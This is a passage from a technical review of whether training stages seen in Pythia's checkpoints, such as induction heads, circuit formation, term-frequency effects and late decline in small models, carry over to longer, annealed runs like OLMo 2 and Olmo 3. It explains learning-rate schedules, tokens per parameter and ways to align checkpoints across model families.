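# Do training stages found in Pythia carry over to longer, annealed language-model training?

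## The Pythia and OLMo 2 training recipes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training starts with random weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and adjusts them over many thousands of small steps. Most research is on the finished model, but a smaller body of work uses copies of the weights saved during training to study in what order abilities appear, how suddenly they appear, and what changes inside the network when they do.

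Much of that work relies on a single suite of models, Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Developers now train on ten or more times as much text, keep the learning rate high for far longer, and finish with a short phase on selected data. A stage that appears reliably in Pythia may therefore be common to language models in general or specific to one recipe from 2023, and telling which requires knowing the recipes in some detail.

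### Terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network, splits the text into tokens, and two tokenizers will often split the same sentence into different numbers of them. At each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens and computes its loss, the average of −log p over the batch, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

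The learning rate scales that movement. Runs usually begin with a short warmup, during which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, because large updates to random weights tend to make training unstable. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave to a small final value, over a length fixed in advance. A warmup-stable-decay schedule instead holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Annealing means lowering the rate towards zero, whether or not the data change at the same time. Annealing matters here because a high rate keeps the weights bouncing around, and the loss drops when the rate comes down.

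A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. An intermediate checkpoint is saved before the planned end of a run, usually while the learning rate is still well above its final value. A full run completes its schedule and uses its whole token budget. Suppose one model has finished a schedule of 300 billion tokens, and another has trained on the first 300 billion tokens of a schedule of 5 trillion. Both have trained on the same amount of text, but the second has completed only 6% of its schedule. Most of the difficulty in comparing Pythia with later models comes from cases like this.

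A developmental stage is a stretch of training marked off by a measurable change in behaviour or internal structure. Its onset is the first point, in tokens or steps, at which the measurement passes a stated threshold. Researchers look for stages because a finished model reveals very little about how it acquired its abilities. If an ability appears suddenly while some structure is forming inside the network, that is evidence, though not proof, that the structure produces the ability. If the order of the training data is on record, researchers can also resume training from a checkpoint with different text, which they can't do with only the final weights. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns switched from masculine to feminine, and measures of gender bias fell on the benchmark they were targeting.

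### The recipes

EleutherAI built Pythia for research and accepted some loss of performance to keep training controlled. The suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of 299.9 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The text comes from the Pile, a curated English collection of about 334 billion tokens by Pythia's own tokenizer, so the runs don't cover all of it. EleutherAI also trained a second set of eight models on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. That copy has only 207 billion tokens, so roughly the last third of each of those runs repeats earlier data.

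In the current Pythia suite, the learning rate follows a cosine schedule over all 143,000 steps and ends at 10% of its peak, according to the configuration table in the paper's appendix, so even a finished model is only partly annealed. Older work may use an earlier version of the suite, in which the learning rate decayed to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models but stopped at 10% of its peak for the smaller ones. Three of the sizes in that version also used batches of 4 million tokens. Biderman and colleagues replaced it on 31 March 2023, reran their analyses, and report that the changes did not affect their findings.

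The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built OLMo 2 to be a competitive model with open data, code and checkpoints. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe two training stages in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Stage 1 is ordinary pretraining on a mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% from the web. For the 7B model, the team planned a cosine learning-rate schedule over 5 trillion tokens but stopped at about 4 trillion, because experience with an earlier OLMo suggested that a linear decay to zero could replace the end of the schedule with little loss in performance. The 13B model had a higher peak learning rate, and the team trained it for the full 5 trillion tokens.

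Stage 2 is mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected data mix. The learning rate falls linearly to zero while the model trains on Dolmino Mix 1124, which combines strictly filtered web pages with academic papers, encyclopedia articles, question-and-answer pairs, instruction data and synthetic mathematics. Mid-training raises benchmark scores considerably. However, the last part of the annealing happens at the same time as the change of data, so the released OLMo 2 models alone are not enough to separate their effects.

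The token totals reported for the three larger OLMo 2 models add together parallel training runs, so they exceed the number of tokens on any single training path. For the 7B, Walsh and colleagues give 4.05 trillion, which is 3.90 trillion from stage 1 plus three stage 2 runs of 50 billion each, all starting from the same checkpoint. The team then averaged the weights of the three results, which is also called souping. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), the announcement of the largest model, the three runs used the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. Each path therefore covered 3.95 trillion tokens, and the released model is an average of the three endpoints rather than a point on any path. The 13B's total of 5.6 trillion adds three runs of 100 billion and one of 300 billion to the 5 trillion of stage 1, so its longest path is 5.3 trillion. The 32B follows the same pattern. (One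 caption in the OLMo 2 report puts its stage 1 at 7 trillion tokens, but the text has 6.06 trillion, and a 6.5-trillion schedule cut off after 6 trillion cannot have reached 7.) The 1B had a single stage 2 run and no averaging, so it is the only OLMo 2 model whose final weights lie at the end of an ordinary training path, which makes it convenient for following a model from start to finish.

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
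|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 7B, 32B |
| Main data | The Pile | OLMo 2 Mix 1124, mostly web | Dolma 3 Mix: web, academic PDFs, code |
| Tokenizer | GPT-NeoX-20B, built on the Pile | Derived from OpenAI's cl100k | As OLMo 2 |
| Sequence length | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192, later 65,536 |
| Architecture | Attention and feed-forward layers in parallel; LayerNorm | Attention, then feed-forward; RMSNorm on layer outputs; normalised queries and keys | As OLMo 2, with a 4,096-token attention window in three of four layers |
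| Tokens per batch | 2.1M | 1B: 2.1M; 7B: 4.2M; 13B, 32B: 8.4M | 7B: 4.2M; 32B: 8.4M |
| Peak rate (×10⁻⁴) | 70M: 10; 160M: 6; 410M, 1.0B: 3; 1.4B: 2; 2.8B: 1.6; 6.9B, 12B: 1.2 | 1B: 4; 7B: 3; 13B: 9; 32B: 6 | 7B: 3; 32B: 6 |
| Planned cosine | 299.9B tokens | 1B, 7B, 13B: 5T; 32B: 6.5T | 7B: 5T, second half stretched to end at 5.93T; 32B: 5.93T |
| Main pretraining | 299.9B tokens | 1B, 7B: about 4T; 13B: 5T; 32B: about 6T | 7B: 5.93T; 32B: 5.5T |
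| Rate at its end, as share of peak | 10% | 1B, 7B: about 20%; 13B: 10%; 32B: 11% | 10% |
| What follows | Nothing | Linear decay to zero over 50B to 300B tokens | 100B of mid-training, then 50B or 100B with long documents, each decaying to zero |

The rows on architecture and tokenizer show differences that limit what a comparison can establish. Ai2 added the normalisation of queries and keys, along with several other changes, because its earlier runs had sudden jumps in the loss. If a researcher finds a stage in Pythia-6.9B but not in OLMo 2 7B, the longer schedule could be the reason, but so could the data, the tokenizer, the batch size or the normalisation, which also changed.

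*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the OLMo 2 recipe and adds a third stage on long documents. The 7B model ends its main pretraining at a learning rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and starts mid-training at 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, with no warmup and half the batch size. This sevenfold increase returns the rate to 69% of its original peak, after which it falls to zero. The long-document stage raises the rate to the same level and anneals it again. Measurements across Olmo 3's checkpoints may well have kinks at the start of both later stages that reflect the optimizer more than any change in ability.

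Newer open suites are available. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on up to 6 trillion tokens. Their settings were close to Olmo 3's, but they replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry forward a fixed-size running summary of the text. Ettinger and colleagues also list Marin, Apertus, Gaperon and LLM360's K2-V2 among fully open models.

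Pythia still has an advantage over the OLMo releases for studying how models change during training. It offers 154 checkpoints per model: the random starting point, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on doubling up to 512, and then every thousandth step. The doubling steps cover the first billion tokens, when the loss falls fastest. Ai2 has released thousands of intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2 and all of those for Olmo 3. Its Hugging Face page for the 32B model, *OLMo 2 0325 32B*, lists checkpoints under names such as "step250000-tokens2098B", which give both the step and the token count. But engineering constraints partly determined the spacing, as Ai2 saved checkpoints less often during the 32B run after finding that uploads were slowing training. The OLMo 2 sizes also differ in batch size and in how many times they go through the data, so differences between them are harder to attribute to size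 alone than in Pythia.

### Tokens per parameter

Pythia's larger models were lightly trained, but its small ones were heavily trained for their size. Raw token counts hide this difference, so the usual measure is training tokens divided by model parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated that a fixed compute budget gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is called the compute-optimal split. Training on many more tokens than that is called overtraining. The term does not imply harm, since developers overtrain on purpose when they want a small model that takes little compute to run.

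The table counts embedding parameters, the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back, and uses the tokens of main pretraining.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 299.9B | 4,300 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4T | 2,800 |
| Pythia-160M | 299.9B | 1,900 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93T | 870 |
| Pythia-410M | 299.9B | 730 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4T | 550 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5T | 370 |
| Pythia-1.0B | 299.9B | 300 |
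| Pythia-1.4B | 299.9B | 210 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6T | 180 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5T | 170 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 299.9B | 107 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 299.9B | 43 |
| Pythia-12B | 299.9B | 25 |

The Pythia rows use the sizes in the models' names. The OLMo 2 parameter counts (about 1.4, 7.3, 13.7 and 33 billion) follow from the layer dimensions and compute figures that Walsh and colleagues publish, and should be right to within a few percent. The ratio for Olmo 3 7B is 870 because Merrill and colleagues give it 6.8 billion parameters. Its main layer dimensions and tokenizer match those of OLMo 2 7B, so the two counts probably differ in how they include the embeddings. At 7.3 billion parameters, the ratio would be about 810.

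Excluding embedding parameters changes the ratio of training tokens to parameters far more for small models. Pythia-70M has only 18.9 million parameters outside its embedding layers, so its ratio rises to about 15,900, while Pythia-12B's rises only from 25 to 26. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses, so a paper that reports a much higher ratio for a small Pythia model may be using that count.

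By this measure, Pythia-410M is more overtrained than OLMo 2 7B. If training far past the compute-optimal point causes some late stage, the small Pythia models should already show it, so a trillion-token run isn't needed to look for it. The OLMo models add heavy overtraining at a size where models are much more capable. Pythia doesn't cover this case, because its 6.9B and 12B models stop at 43 and 25 tokens per parameter. A researcher therefore can't match the two families on both size and tokens per parameter. At similar sizes the ratio differs by more than tenfold, and although Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 7B have roughly similar ratios, the OLMo model is almost eighteen times as large.

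### The learning rate at equal token counts

Suppose instead that one simply compares the two suites after the same number of tokens. For a cosine that ends at 10% of its peak, and leaving warmup aside, the rate after t tokens of a schedule of length T is

rate(t) = peak × [0.1 + 0.9 × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2].

Biderman and colleagues report one of the changes they call a phase change after step 65,000 in Pythia, which is t = 136 billion tokens. Pythia is then 45% of the way through its schedule, and the formula gives a learning rate of 61.5% of its peak. At the same token count, OLMo 2 7B is less than 3% of the way through its planned 5 trillion tokens, and its learning rate is 99.8% of its peak. At 300 billion tokens, Pythia has finished training at 10% of its peak rate, while OLMo 2 7B is still at 99%.

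The learning rates differ even more in absolute terms, because their peaks also differ. At 300 billion tokens, the rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Pythia-6.9B and just under 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo 2 7B, about 25 times higher. The OLMo 2 7B rate falls to 61.5% of its peak only at about 2.3 trillion tokens.

In other words, the first few hundred billion tokens of a long cosine schedule are close to training at a constant rate. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how architecture affects the extension of models to long texts, provides a small direct check. It trained its models for 140 billion tokens on the Olmo 3 7B recipe, and repeated one development run with a schedule of 7 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Loss and benchmark results were nearly identical, as the formula predicts, because the two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point at 140 billion tokens. This is only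 one pair of runs, but there is little reason to expect a different result from others.

Between 136 and 300 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate falls by more than four fifths, while OLMo 2 7B's stays nearly constant. A change that occurs in both models over that stretch therefore does not require a falling learning rate. If it occurs only in Pythia, the falling rate is one possible cause, along with differences in data and architecture.

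### Four ways to align two runs

Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts is one of several ways to compare runs, and the choice can decide whether a stage seems to carry over. The right measure depends on what drives the stage, which is usually not yet known. But if an ability appears at the same point in many runs by one measure and at scattered points by the others, that is evidence about its cause.

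Comparing the models at equal token counts suits changes that depend on how much text a model has seen. It is easy, and better than comparing them at equal step counts, because OLMo 2 7B's batches are twice as large as Pythia's: 300 billion tokens is 143,000 steps for Pythia and about 71,500 for OLMo 2 7B. However, it may pair a nearly annealed model with one at full learning rate.

Alignment by tokens per parameter suits changes that depend on how fully a model has used its capacity. Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 7B are so close in size that it hardly differs from alignment by tokens. For the small Pythia models, it can't cover the whole training run, because OLMo 2 7B was not trained on enough tokens. OLMo 2 7B would have needed about 5.3 trillion tokens to match the end of Pythia-410M's training, and about 31 trillion to match the end of Pythia-70M's.

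When annealing is the suspected cause, the natural choice is to match checkpoints by fraction of schedule. Step 65,000 in Pythia then corresponds to about 2.3 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 7B, and both models are at 61.5% of their peak learning rates. However, OLMo 2 7B has trained on about 17 times as much text. Matching this way also requires specifying the schedule, because OLMo 2 7B ended stage 1 at roughly 80% of its planned cosine schedule, and stage 2 has its own schedule and data mix.

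The remaining option is to compare checkpoints with equal loss, on the assumption that models which predict text equally well have probably learned similar things. Training loss is unsuitable for this because it depends on the training data. Walsh and colleagues point out that OLMo 2 has a higher training loss than its predecessor simply because the data changed. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. A fair comparison needs the same held-out text for both models and a unit such as bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes and so doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

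Models with equal loss can still differ in ability. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 7B's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and matched its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer. Merrill and colleagues had kept the two models' training settings as close as they could. Pythia's and OLMo 2's settings differ much more, so some disagreement between loss and benchmark scores is to be expected.

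## Stages observed in Pythia's checkpoints

Most of the stages researchers have reported in Pythia begin within the first 10 billion tokens, or about 3% of training. The later ones are harder to interpret because the learning rate is falling by then. The findings date from 2023 to 2025.

### The first 10 billion tokens

*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024) measured when Pythia models learn to repeat words from earlier in the same text. Each test was a short story in which someone reads a list of three unrelated nouns, has a cup of coffee, and reads the list again. The score is 1 − L₂/L₁, where L₁ is a noun's loss in the original list and L₂ is its loss in the repetition. A score of 0% means seeing the list first did not help, and 100% means the model predicted the repetition perfectly.

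They tested eight model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 18 checkpoints. The 14M and 31M models are additions to Pythia's original eight sizes. The score began to rise after about 1 billion tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion for the larger models and roughly 20 billion for the 14M and 31M. By the end of training it was close to 100% for every model above 31M and about 80% for the two smallest. When the later list contained different nouns, the score stayed below 10%, so the improvement did not come merely from having more text. The checkpoints tested around the onset are at 0.5, 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so the timing is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

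Armeni and colleagues also found that, around the onset, models retrieved concrete nouns such as "canister" better than abstract ones such as "respite", by 7 to 17 percentage points. By the end of training, only the smallest models still had a slight advantage for concrete nouns.

A plausible cause of the onset is the formation of particular attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked such heads by looking for circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that account for a model's performance on a task. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model reads that John and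 Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". They estimated how much each connection mattered by replacing its activations with those from a sentence with the roles swapped. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it in this way.

They repeated the search at every checkpoint for models from 70M to 2.8B, and measured only performance for the 6.9B and 12B models to save compute. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Immediately afterward, the models became able to complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the sentence about John and Mary, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on that task. The timing, along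 with tests showing that the circuits depend on these heads, is fairly good evidence that the heads produce the ability.

On indirect object identification, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as slowly as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit on how quickly the attention heads can form. Another possible reason is that the 12B model's peak learning rate is a fifth of the 160M model's.

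Every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, so a shared onset might simply reflect the contents of the first few billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a check by adding nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, each with a new random seed that changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled into batches. Across seeds and tasks, models still began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, emerge at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M.

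A particular order of text therefore does not cause the stages, at least in models up to 410M parameters. The mix of text could still cause them, because all the seeds draw on the Pile. Tigges and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which models learn skills in order of how often the data require them.

### Changes after accuracy levels off

A network can reorganise a good deal internally without losing performance, as in two cases from Pythia-160M. One head in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, when the learning rate was still 98% of its peak. The model's main successor head, which makes "Friday" more likely after "Thursday", lost that role towards the end of training just as another head took it over.

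Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads. In the finished Pythia-160M, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the name-movers copy the remaining name. For each step, they disabled the relevant heads and measured the effect as a share of the effect of disabling every component that could have mattered. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It stayed stable from the formation of the circuit to the end of training, in models from 160M to 2.8B. They conclude that circuits found in small models can be informative about longer training runs too. This seems plausible, but it is an extrapolation because their longest run is 300 billion tokens. They also point out that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, may behave differently.

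In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied what the models represent rather than which attention heads perform a task. They used a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each checkpoint has its own weights for translating to and from the dictionary, so researchers can compare how much the same feature matters at different points in training. The dictionary had 16,384 features and described activations from the model's middle layer.

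Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. Bayazit and colleagues compared the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. (The last is the end of training, where the actual total is 299.9 billion tokens. The 286 billion figure is what 143,000 steps would give with batches of exactly 2 million tokens.) They ranked the features by estimating how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if each one were set to zero.

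Many of the important features at 1 billion tokens respond to specific fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". At 4 billion tokens, one responds to plural nouns that denote people, and at the end of training some respond to prepositions and to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Most of the important features are common to the 4-billion and final checkpoints, but some matter only at the end, so the representations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Because there is no checkpoint between these two, it is unclear whether the new features formed while the learning rate was high or during its decay. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of the features depend on human judgement.

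They applied the same method to two other models. OLMo-1B, from the generation before OLMo 2, was studied at up to 3 trillion tokens. It also moved from specific tokens towards grammatical categories, over a longer period. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model studied at up to 341 billion tokens, features for single languages gradually gave way to features that several languages share.

### Term frequency and memorisation

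The original 2023 Pythia paper reports the best-known change in the middle of the models' training. Biderman and colleagues tested the models on multiplication, addition and trivia questions, and counted how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the training text up to each checkpoint. They report a phase change after step 65,000 (136 billion tokens), when accuracy becomes correlated with this frequency in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more. The correlation is absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models.

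Their detailed results for multiplication look more gradual. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers tested, with four solved examples in the prompt. The learning rates follow from the cosine formula.

| Step | Tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 27B | 98% | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
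| 39,000 | 82B | 84% | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 136B | 61% | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 191B | 36% | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 245B | 17% | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 10% | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

In both larger models, the gap more than doubles between steps 13,000 and 39,000. The difference between model sizes is therefore much clearer than the timing of the change at 136 billion tokens. Part of the widening is probably also unavoidable, because a model that gets almost every problem wrong can't have a large gap, so the gap has to grow as the model learns to multiply common numbers.

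Biderman and colleagues ran these tests on the models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Those models begin to repeat their data at about step 99,000. The 2.8B model's gap rises by 20 points between steps 91,000 and 117,000, and repetition could account for some of that increase, but not for the earlier rise.

The other well-known result from the same paper is that memorisation showed no distinct stage. Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorise text seen late in training more than text seen early. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. In the 12B model, the number of memorised sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, as expected if memorised sequences occurred at random and at a constant average rate. They concluded that the order of training has little effect on memorisation, and that a developer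 can't protect sensitive text from being memorised by placing it at the beginning or end of training.

The evidence for this is a plot comparing the observed counts with the Poisson distribution. The plot ignores the order of the batches, so a slow drift in the rate would appear only as slightly too much spread. The model has also had less time to forget recent text, but it changed less in response to that text because it saw it at a tenth of the peak learning rate, and these two effects might cancel out. If they do, the balance could be different in a run that anneals to zero.

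### Late decline in the small models

Some of the smallest Pythia models get worse towards the end of training. This decline is already visible in the original paper's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Model | Width | Tokens per parameter at the end | LAMBADA accuracy at step 93,000 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 4,300 | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| 160M | 768 | 1,900 | 36.8% | 32.8% |
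| 410M | 1,024 | 730 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| 1.0B | 2,048 | 300 | 54.9% | 56.2% |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 210 | 59.2% | 61.6% |
| 12B | 5,120 | 25 | 68.4% | 70.5% |

Width here is the number of values in the vector that represents each token inside the network.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied this decline in *Why do small language models underperform?* They measured the loss on 50,000 tokens from the Pile and found that it rose late in training for models up to 410M. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Pythia-160M scored 79.6% at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at the end. They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and token count, to the models from 410M upwards. The smaller models' final checkpoints were 8% worse than predicted on average, while their best checkpoints were only about 4% worse. This is odd because the learning rate was still falling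 after the best checkpoints, which normally reduces the loss. The annealing may have hidden part of the decline.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that, across their ten seeds, benchmark performance dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size below 410M, so the decline is not specific to one run.

Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' limited width rather than to overtraining, although the models that decline are also the most overtrained in the suite. A language model's last step multiplies a vector of width d by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in Pythia's case. If one stacks the scores for many contexts into a table, its rank (the number of independent patterns it can contain) is at most d. When modeling natural language requires more patterns than that, no setting of the weights can produce the correct probabilities in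 every context, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

To find out where the limit matters, they froze larger pretrained models and trained new output layers of restricted rank on top. Performance was noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also examined the output layers of the small Pythia models during training. The singular values, which measure how strongly the layer uses each direction, became more and more even until a few abruptly became dominant, at roughly the time performance fell.

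This is good evidence that a narrow model has a lower performance limit. It is weaker evidence about the decline, because the width stays the same throughout training, and a fixed limit more easily explains why a model stops improving than why it gets worse. The sudden change in the output layer might connect the width to the decline, but Godey and colleagues observed it alongside the decline and did not test whether it was the cause. The 410M model also fits their account poorly, since its loss rises late in training although its final layer doesn't degenerate as those of the smaller models do.

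It is also impossible to separate width from overtraining within Pythia, because the narrowest models have the most tokens per parameter, as the table shows. Both explanations could be true, since a narrow model might decline only after very long training. A test would need a wide model trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, or narrow models with different widths but the same parameter count.

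Overtraining by itself clearly does no immediate damage. van der Wal and colleagues note that benchmarks kept improving past the compute-optimal point. The 410M model reached that point at about 8.2 billion tokens and was trained on 36 times as many. Some declines are also unrelated to either explanation. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) found eight tasks on which Pythia-12B got worse during training, although it is the widest model in the suite and stops at only 25 tokens per parameter. Larger models declined more on five of these tasks, including two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Because these declines were limited to particular tasks while the model improved overall, they are probably a different phenomenon from the rising loss of the small models.

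### One schedule for every run

At any given step, all Pythia models of one size and dataset have processed the same number of tokens and have the same learning rate. In the original suite, they have also been trained on the same text. If something happens at step 65,000, the step number alone isn't enough to tell whether the token count, the learning rate or the text caused it. The table lists the learning rate at each onset. Warmup ends at around step 2,000, or 4 billion tokens, according to van der Wal and colleagues.

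| Finding | Measure | Sizes | Onset in tokens | Learning rate, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Accuracy | 1.0B | Between 0.13B and 4B | Rising |
| Verbatim retrieval | Fall in loss on repeated nouns | 14M to 12B | About 1B | Rising |
| Induction heads | Behaviour of heads in circuits | 70M to 2.8B | About 2B | Rising |
| Non-random benchmark answers | Accuracy, ten seeds | 14M to 410M | About 2B | Rising |
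| Name-mover heads | Behaviour of heads in circuits | 160M to 2.8B | 2B to 8B | Rising, then about 100% |
| Term-frequency effect | Accuracy on common and rare terms | 2.8B and above | 136B as reported; gap already wide at 82B | 61%; 84% |
| Late decline | Benchmark accuracy, ten seeds | 14M to 160M | Between 21B and 210B | Between 99% and 29% |

A falling learning rate can't explain any of the first five findings, because the decay had barely begun by then. Warmup might still affect their timing, since a model learns little while its learning rate is close to zero. The term-frequency effect can begin without a low learning rate, since the gap had widened considerably by step 39,000, but the decay could well have contributed to the rest of the increase.

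The new seeds rule out data order as an explanation, but only for models up to 410M. The term-frequency effect appears from 2.8B upwards, where there is only one run per size on each version of the Pile, and single runs can mislead. Two of the ten runs at 410M had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, and a researcher with only one of those runs might have mistaken the drop for a stage.

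Some apparent stages may mostly reflect the learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, or probes, to read grammatical and semantic information from the models' activations, and measured the angle between the probes at consecutive checkpoints. The angle peaked around the end of warmup and then fell to about 20° by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. Smaller weight updates produce smaller changes in what the model represents, so the falling angle may not mean that learning is complete. If the angle does depend on the schedule, it should stay high for far longer in OLMo 2 7B.

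They also fitted a five-state statistical model to summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. For a given model size, the state changes usually came at about the same step in every seed. The paper's text places two of the four changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but its table places them between about 18,000 and 73,000. At all five sizes, one of the changes falls on average between steps 58,000 and 73,000, close to the reported onset of the term-frequency effect. The evidence that the two are connected is weak, because a five-state model will tend to divide even a gradual drift into separate stretches, and all of these runs follow the same schedule.

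Pythia's earlier version, in which the learning rate for the two largest models was annealed to zero, gave the same findings. This comparison cannot show whether the learning rate matters, because the rates differed too little at step 65,000, when they were 57% of peak under the old schedule and 61% under the new one.

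## Comparisons of model families over the first few hundred billion tokens

Pythia's early stages occur before its learning rate has fallen much, so a longer schedule should change them little. If one of these stages is missing in another model family, the data, tokenizer, batch size or architecture is a more likely cause than the schedule. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measured several families in the same way mostly found the same changes in the same order. The timing varies more, and in the OLMo models many of the changes begin before the first public checkpoint or between checkpoints.

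### Word frequencies and n-grams

A model could beat chance without using the text, by favouring common words. A word's unigram probability is its overall frequency. Its n-gram probability is its probability given the preceding n − 1 words, so a bigram probability uses one preceding word and a trigram probability uses two. All of these are calculated by counting sequences in the training text.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely models follow n-gram statistics at 1,418 checkpoints. For tens of thousands of words in web sentences absent from the training data, they correlated each checkpoint's log-probabilities with those from n-grams of one to five words. The correlation with word frequency peaks first, then the one with bigrams, then those with longer n-grams. As the correlation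 with a longer n-gram rises, the correlations with shorter ones fall, and they fall furthest in the larger models.

Word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This leaves more room for other abilities than it may seem. Common and rare words differ so much in log-probability that even a crude predictor explains much of the variance, and whether a model answers a question correctly may depend on a few words that n-grams don't help predict.

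The comparison includes Pythia and a set of GPT-2 models trained on the web collection OpenWebText, as well as 18 small models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, but not OLMo 2. The 18 models use six random seeds for each of three architectures: Pythia's transformer and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. All three architectures trained on the same text at the same steps, up to 2.1 billion tokens, so aligning them by steps or by tokens is equivalent. From step 80, or 42 million tokens, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across both seeds and architectures. The phases therefore don't require attention or the Pile, which is a good reason to expect them in OLMo 2.

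Early in training, attention seems to do little that depends on the particular passage. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced each attention head with its mean field, which is roughly what the head does on average across a corpus for a given type of token. At first, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged. Around the onset of induction heads, the original and modified models diverged, and the gap then widened. This fits the n-gram phases, since a model with such attention can learn which words tend to go together but can't use a name that appeared two sentences ago. The test covered Pythia at 160M, 1.4B and 12B, so it replicates the stage across sizes but not across training recipes. The paper also covers models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, but only after training.

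### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, normally require at least two layers of attention. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head uses that record to find which earlier token to copy.

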